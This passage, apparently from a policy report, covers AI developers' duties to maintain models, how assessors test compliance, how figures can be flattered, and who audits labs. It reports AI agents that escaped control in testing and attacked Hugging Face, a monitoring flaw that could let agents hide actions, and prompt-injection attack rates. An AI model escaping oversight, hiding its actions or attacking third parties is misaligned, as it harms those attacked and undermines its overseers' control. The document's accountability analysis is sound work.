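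Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, a popular model, in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to others by request through the API (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). The company has not promised to do this for other models.

### Systems that nobody supports

Copies of openly released weights can stay in use long after their developer has stopped supporting them, and the developer cannot repair copies on other people's computers. A company that builds its product on such a model remains the product's provider under the AI Act and must monitor the product, repair it or withdraw it. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then sells it counts as its manufacturer.

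The original developer's position is less certain. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the developer released the weights commercially, a claimant could argue that it still has the "ability to supply" a corrected version, and therefore control. The developer would answer that it cannot make anyone install the correction. The directive's wording favours the claimant, but a court might hesitate to hold a developer responsible for a copy whose owner had ignored the correction. When someone privately runs an old model that its developer released non-commercially, these laws do not require anyone to keep it safe.

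A system can also be orphaned when its developer goes out of business. If B became insolvent, its hosted product would probably stop, but a copy on Employer C's servers could keep running. C would still have to monitor it and suspend it if it became dangerous, but nobody would have to repair it unless another company took over B's role. If C paid a contractor to modify the product substantially, C would become the provider.

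An injured person might still be able to claim from A, as the maker of a defective component, or from the importer if the product came from outside the EU. If nobody can pay, the directive allows but does not require member states to use compensation schemes. The AI Act requires member states to arrange for a bankrupt provider's technical documentation to remain available to the authorities, which preserves the evidence but does not repair the product.

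Before buying, C could reduce this risk by requiring B to deposit its code, instructions, test cases and settings with a third party, which would release them to C if B closed. The deposit would not contain A's model, so C would also need the right to take over B's access to it. If A closed, that right might not help, and B would need a second supplier whose model it had already tested.

The third case is a customer whose approval depends on a version that the developer is about to retire. For example, a medical company may hold an authorisation that covers software built on one particular model. The developer gives 60 days' notice, but testing the successor and obtaining a new authorisation takes nine months. The medical company is responsible for the authorisation and may not switch models just to keep its service running. The developer owes the company the notice promised in its contract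 or published policy, but generally has no duty to keep the old version available.

The company therefore has to solve this problem before it seeks approval. It can include a change of model in its predetermined change control plan, or sign a contract that keeps the version available until a fixed date. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for a model after shutting it down, but does not guarantee this. The company could also avoid the deadline by running a model on its own servers, though it would then have to maintain the model. If none of these is possible, the company should not build a medical product on that model.

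## Judging whether the duty has been met

To judge whether a developer has met a duty, an assessor has to turn the duty into a claim that evidence could prove false. For robustness, Owotogbe and colleagues define such a claim as one that specifies the system, the conditions and the acceptance criterion (the result that counts as good enough). "Company B's product is robust" lacks conditions and a criterion, so an assessor could replace it with "Company B's product agrees with experienced recruiters on at least 85% of CVs photographed with a phone."

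### An assessor's procedure

Suppose B's contract with Employer C requires B to test its product every month and correct any fall below 85% accuracy within 30 days. C first writes down who must act, to what standard, how often, and what record they must keep. Before asking B for anything, C also writes down what would show a breach, such as a month without a test, or a result below 85% that is still not corrected after 30 days. Otherwise C may accept whatever B sends.

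C then asks for the raw results of six months that C has picked, with the date of each test. What an assessor can obtain depends on the type of access it has. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish *black-box* access (sending the system inputs and reading its outputs), *white-box* access (inspecting the model's weights and internal computations) and *outside-the-box* access (reading code, documents, data and internal test results). Even white-box access would not help C here, because the weights hold no record of whether B ran its test in April.

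Next, C tests the product on 200 old CVs with known answers. If it gets 148 right (74%), chance is very unlikely to explain the gap from 85%. A score of 164 (82%) would not show that the product's accuracy is below 85%, since a product with a true accuracy of 85% will often score that low on 200 cases.

Finally, C records a finding for each month: kept, broken, not disclosed, or not yet due. If B sends five results but leaves out April's, C records April as "not disclosed". C changes that to "broken" only if B admits skipping the test or the logs show that none ran. C could avoid this difficulty with a contract term that counts a missing record as a missed test.

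Outsiders without a contract have to decide how far a developer's silence about some piece of work is evidence that it wasn't done. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developer has or hasn't done the work. If 80% of developers that do such work would publicise it, silence lowers the probability that this one did it from 50% to about 17%. If only 20% would publicise it, the probability falls only to 44%. Silence about a bug bounty is therefore good evidence that there isn't one, because a bounty works only if people know about it. Silence about how a company guards its model weights is much weaker evidence that it doesn't guard them, because publishing the details could help a thief.

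### Figures and how to flatter them

Developers can improve almost any figure without improving the system, often without lying.

| Property | Figure | How it can look better without improvement | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maturity** | Overdue corrective actions | Staff move the due dates or close items as "accepted risk" | Original due dates, and the test that closed each item |
| **Maturity** | Faults that return after repair | Staff log each return as a new fault | Causes, matched across incidents |
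| **Robustness** | Time to repair a safeguard | The clock starts when staff confirm the severity | Time from the first report, including the slowest case |
| **Robustness** | Success rate of attacks | Testers are unskilled or get one attempt | Attempts, hours and access for each tester |
| **Reliability** | Failure rate by version | A narrower definition of failure, or easier users | One fixed definition, with exposure and results by group |
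| **Reliability** | Regressions after an update | The developer tests only the tasks it trained on | Tasks that customers chose |
| **Controllability** | Time to stop in a rehearsal | Staff know the date and rehearse at eleven in the morning | Unannounced rehearsals that include keys and stray copies |
| **Controllability** | Share of agent activity under monitoring | Unmonitored activity drops out of the total | The share of all activity, and how many alerts people read |

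For example, a developer with 40 corrective actions, 12 of them late, has 30% overdue. If a manager postpones the due dates of nine late actions, the figure immediately falls to 7.5%, even though none of the nine has been completed.

The number of attempts can change an attack success rate just as much. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker of model safety in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers who hid instructions in material the model was processing succeeded against an open Nvidia model within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time. The best result was 2.3%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, the rates per attack would be about 17% for the Nvidia model and under 0.2% for Gemini. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but an attacker can usually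 try more than once.

A developer that knows which figures an assessor will request can focus on improving only those. An assessor should therefore keep some tests private and change a few of the figures it requests each year.

### Ten questions about one developer

OpenAI is a good subject for a trial assessment because it has published a lot and others have examined it closely. The questions below apply to its May 2026 framework and its other public statements.

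| Question | Answer | Basis | What outsiders cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Does it promise to reassess its framework by a fixed date?** | Yes | At least every 12 months | Whether it will; the first is not due until May 2027 |
| **2. Does the framework promise a new Model Report on a fixed schedule?** | No | It will "determine whether to update" every six months | What it decided, and why |
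| **3. Does it set an interval for lighter tests after release?** | No | It "may from time to time" run them | How often it runs them |
| **4. Does it promise to announce even subtle updates to its models?** | Yes | Its stated policy since the flattery episode of 2025 | Whether it has made changes without announcing them |
| **5. Does it set a time limit for pausing after a severe internal alert?** | Yes | 30 minutes, unless staff show that the alert is false | Results of rehearsals |
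| **6. Does it promise a review after every incident?** | No | A retrospective "if needed" | How many incidents had one |
| **7. Does it have a public policy on disclosing misbehaviour of uncertain importance?** | Yes | Transparency "even when significance is uncertain" | Incidents it has not found or not disclosed |
| **8. Can readers work out how much safer long conversations about suicide became?** | No | Safe responses "improved by 50%", with no starting rate | The rates before and after |
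| **9. Did its October 2026 API retirements give the standard notice?** | No | Three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1; the policy promises six | Whether an exception applied |
| **10. Had outsiders confirmed its repairs to internal monitoring when they reported in October?** | No | The evaluators had not verified them | Whether the repairs work |

The policy in question 7 dates from 16 September, as Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports.

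OpenAI gets four yeses out of ten, but the total is less useful than the individual answers. Only the answer to question 9 points to a probable breach, and even that is uncertain because the policy on notice has exceptions for safety and legal compliance. The answers to questions 2, 3 and 6 show that promises are missing, but OpenAI may still do the work. As a signatory of the Code of Practice, it has committed to the six-month report anyway. All four yeses are for promises, and outsiders mostly can't see whether OpenAI keeps them. The total also depends on which questions are included. Asking whether OpenAI publishes a minimum notice period, for instance, would have added a yes.

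### What studies of compliance have found

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering areas such as adversarial testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only for public evidence. Two team members independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team resolved the disagreements.

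The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed last, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Some details show how fragile such scores are. Companies scored highest on marking synthetic audio and images, at 92%, but half of them got the points automatically because they made no models that produce either. The average for protecting model weights is 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The whole difference seems to come from Palantir, which has full marks in the grid of scores and zero in the text. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

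The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Five of the companies answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew, weighting the indicators by their own judgement, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers criticised four companies, including the top three, for weakening or dropping pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

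The 2025 AI Agent Index documented 30 agents using public information and correspondence with developers, and found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations.

Developers have reasonable objections to these scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised the White House that they would publish evidence, so a zero may mean "not disclosed". Some information is sensitive, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. Companies also read the commitments differently. Meta counted its public documents as information sharing, while the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that wasn't already public. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Its indicators also include answering its own survey and endorsing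 a call to prohibit superintelligence, but a company could decline both and still maintain its products well.

These objections make low scores less conclusive, but they do less to excuse them. A company that wants credit for its work can usually publish something about it without helping attackers, and at least one company met each of the indicators on weight security. High scores deserve the same suspicion. The institute named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment based on evidence up to 3 June, and less than six weeks later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. One case does not discredit the index, but it shows how little readers can learn from public documents about whether staff will act on an alert.

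Both studies also measure a continuing duty at a single date. A company that opened a bug bounty in 2023 and stopped reading the reports in 2024 could have kept its point. To judge whether a company continues to meet the duty, an assessor needs to repeat the same measurement at several dates.

### Who may check

| Checker | What they can see | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Public indexes** | Published documents and survey answers | Bad publicity |
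| **Outside testers, such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan** | How available models respond | A low ranking; customers may choose another model |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Agreed internal systems, documents and staff | Private findings, repairs and a public report |
| **EU AI Office** | Documents it demands, and the model itself | Orders to restrict or withdraw a model; fines |
| **State attorney general** | What subpoenas and a court can obtain | A court order and penalties |

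Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state, and its SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers' models. Some federal legislators also want independent security audits of the most powerful models. The value of an audit depends on whether the auditor may read logs and interview engineers or only compares one policy with another.

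A developer that pays its auditor can replace it with a more lenient one the next year, so someone other than the product team should choose the auditor, for a fixed term. Publicly funded regulators avoid this problem. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, although it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the companies it ranks. The results show no obvious favour to Nvidia, since one of its models did worst on hidden instructions.

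Embedded evaluators work inside the company for a time. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to test how well it monitors its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two worked under escort, on devices that never left the building, and could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had done so.

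Even with this access, the researchers could only estimate how much of the agents' activity the monitor covered. They estimated that 75% to 94% of internal traffic for OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. Customers could not have learned from any public document that as much as a quarter of this traffic might be outside the monitoring system.

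In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
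- Goodfire will analyse models during training.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward).
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Each organisation gets access according to "what each evaluation needs". Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that this access falls short of Altman's pledge (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). He is right, because an assessor with access to selected systems is less likely than an employee to come across a problem that nobody thought to include in the scope. OpenAI's staff came across such a problem when they noticed the agents' message board.

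Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The terms improve on the summer pilot's in one way, by letting Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then judge whether a clean result means that Apollo looked and found nothing or that it could not look.

OpenAI also says these assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable. Mowshowitz thinks the November agreements plausibly satisfy it, which suggests the accord commits companies to less than the two chief executives had offered two weeks earlier.

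This is little help to C, because nobody listed in the table routinely checks whether a CV-ranking product still ranks CVs as well as it did at release. C therefore has to get that evidence by contract.

### Can anyone show a breach?

Critics of "continuous improvement" argue that nobody can ever prove a breach of it. They are right when a document uses the phrase without further detail, as the Beijing principles do.

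The usual reply is to set fixed intervals and thresholds and publish any changes to them. This works well for duties with a deadline, such as giving notice before retiring a model. But a precise promise also gives a company a reason to loosen it, as Anthropic did after missing its evaluation interval in 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 evidence sheet, Anthropic was running full tests after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of further training. The company has since rewritten that policy. Publishing changes lets outsiders see when a promise is weakened, but does not prevent the company from weakening it.

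Improvement is harder to check than activity. Suppose a developer must cut its rate of serious failures by a fifth each year, starting from one in 1,000 sessions. An assessor would need about 350,000 labelled sessions in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the cut, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for detecting a doubling. Hardly anyone could afford to label that many sessions. The rule would also be hardest on developers that had already removed most of their faults.

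An assessor can check whether the developer looked for faults, repaired the serious ones by a set date, and adopted defences that its competitors already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of such defences. This standard rises as the industry improves, and a developer either has a given defence or doesn't. A workable duty to improve would therefore require the developer to adopt each defence in the standard within, say, six months or publish its reasons for refusing.

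Someone must also have the power to act on a breach. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI failed to improve continuously. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while breaking its internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. It wants a court to order safe testing and make the company pay.

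No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), said the suit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and notified those affected. If the state wins, a developer's public description of its safety work could bind it even where no AI law applies. That would strengthen existing promises, but company lawyers might respond by publishing fewer, which is a good reason for laws to require such promises as well.

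The complaint also shows how hard it is to get evidence. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If an attorney general with subpoena power has this much trouble, an employer with a standard contract will get very little by asking.

### When paperwork displaces engineering

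Engineers often complain that this checking takes time from repairs. If B has two people on monitoring and a monthly compliance report takes one of them four days, B loses about a tenth of their working time. The reports may also change nothing. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, argues that much AI governance observes systems without controlling whether they stay in use. A dashboard can show falling accuracy for months without anyone acting if no rule requires a response. Alsayed works for an assurance consultancy, and his remedy adds several new scores and classifications, which may worsen the problem he describes. The Safety Index gives his argument some independent support. Its reviewers found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some still lacked measurable thresholds or clear authority to decide.

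Some checking is engineering work. For example, the summer pilot at OpenAI found faults that the company says it then repaired. An unannounced rehearsal tests whether a system can be stopped in practice, which a written stop procedure cannot do.

The best way to avoid useless paperwork is to take evidence from records that engineers need anyway: test results, repair tickets, logs and rehearsal times. If B can give C read-only access to these, it should not write C a separate report. For each document that remains, the assessor can ask what decision it has changed in the past year. If nobody can name one and the law doesn't require the document, B should stop producing it and spend the time labelling CVs.
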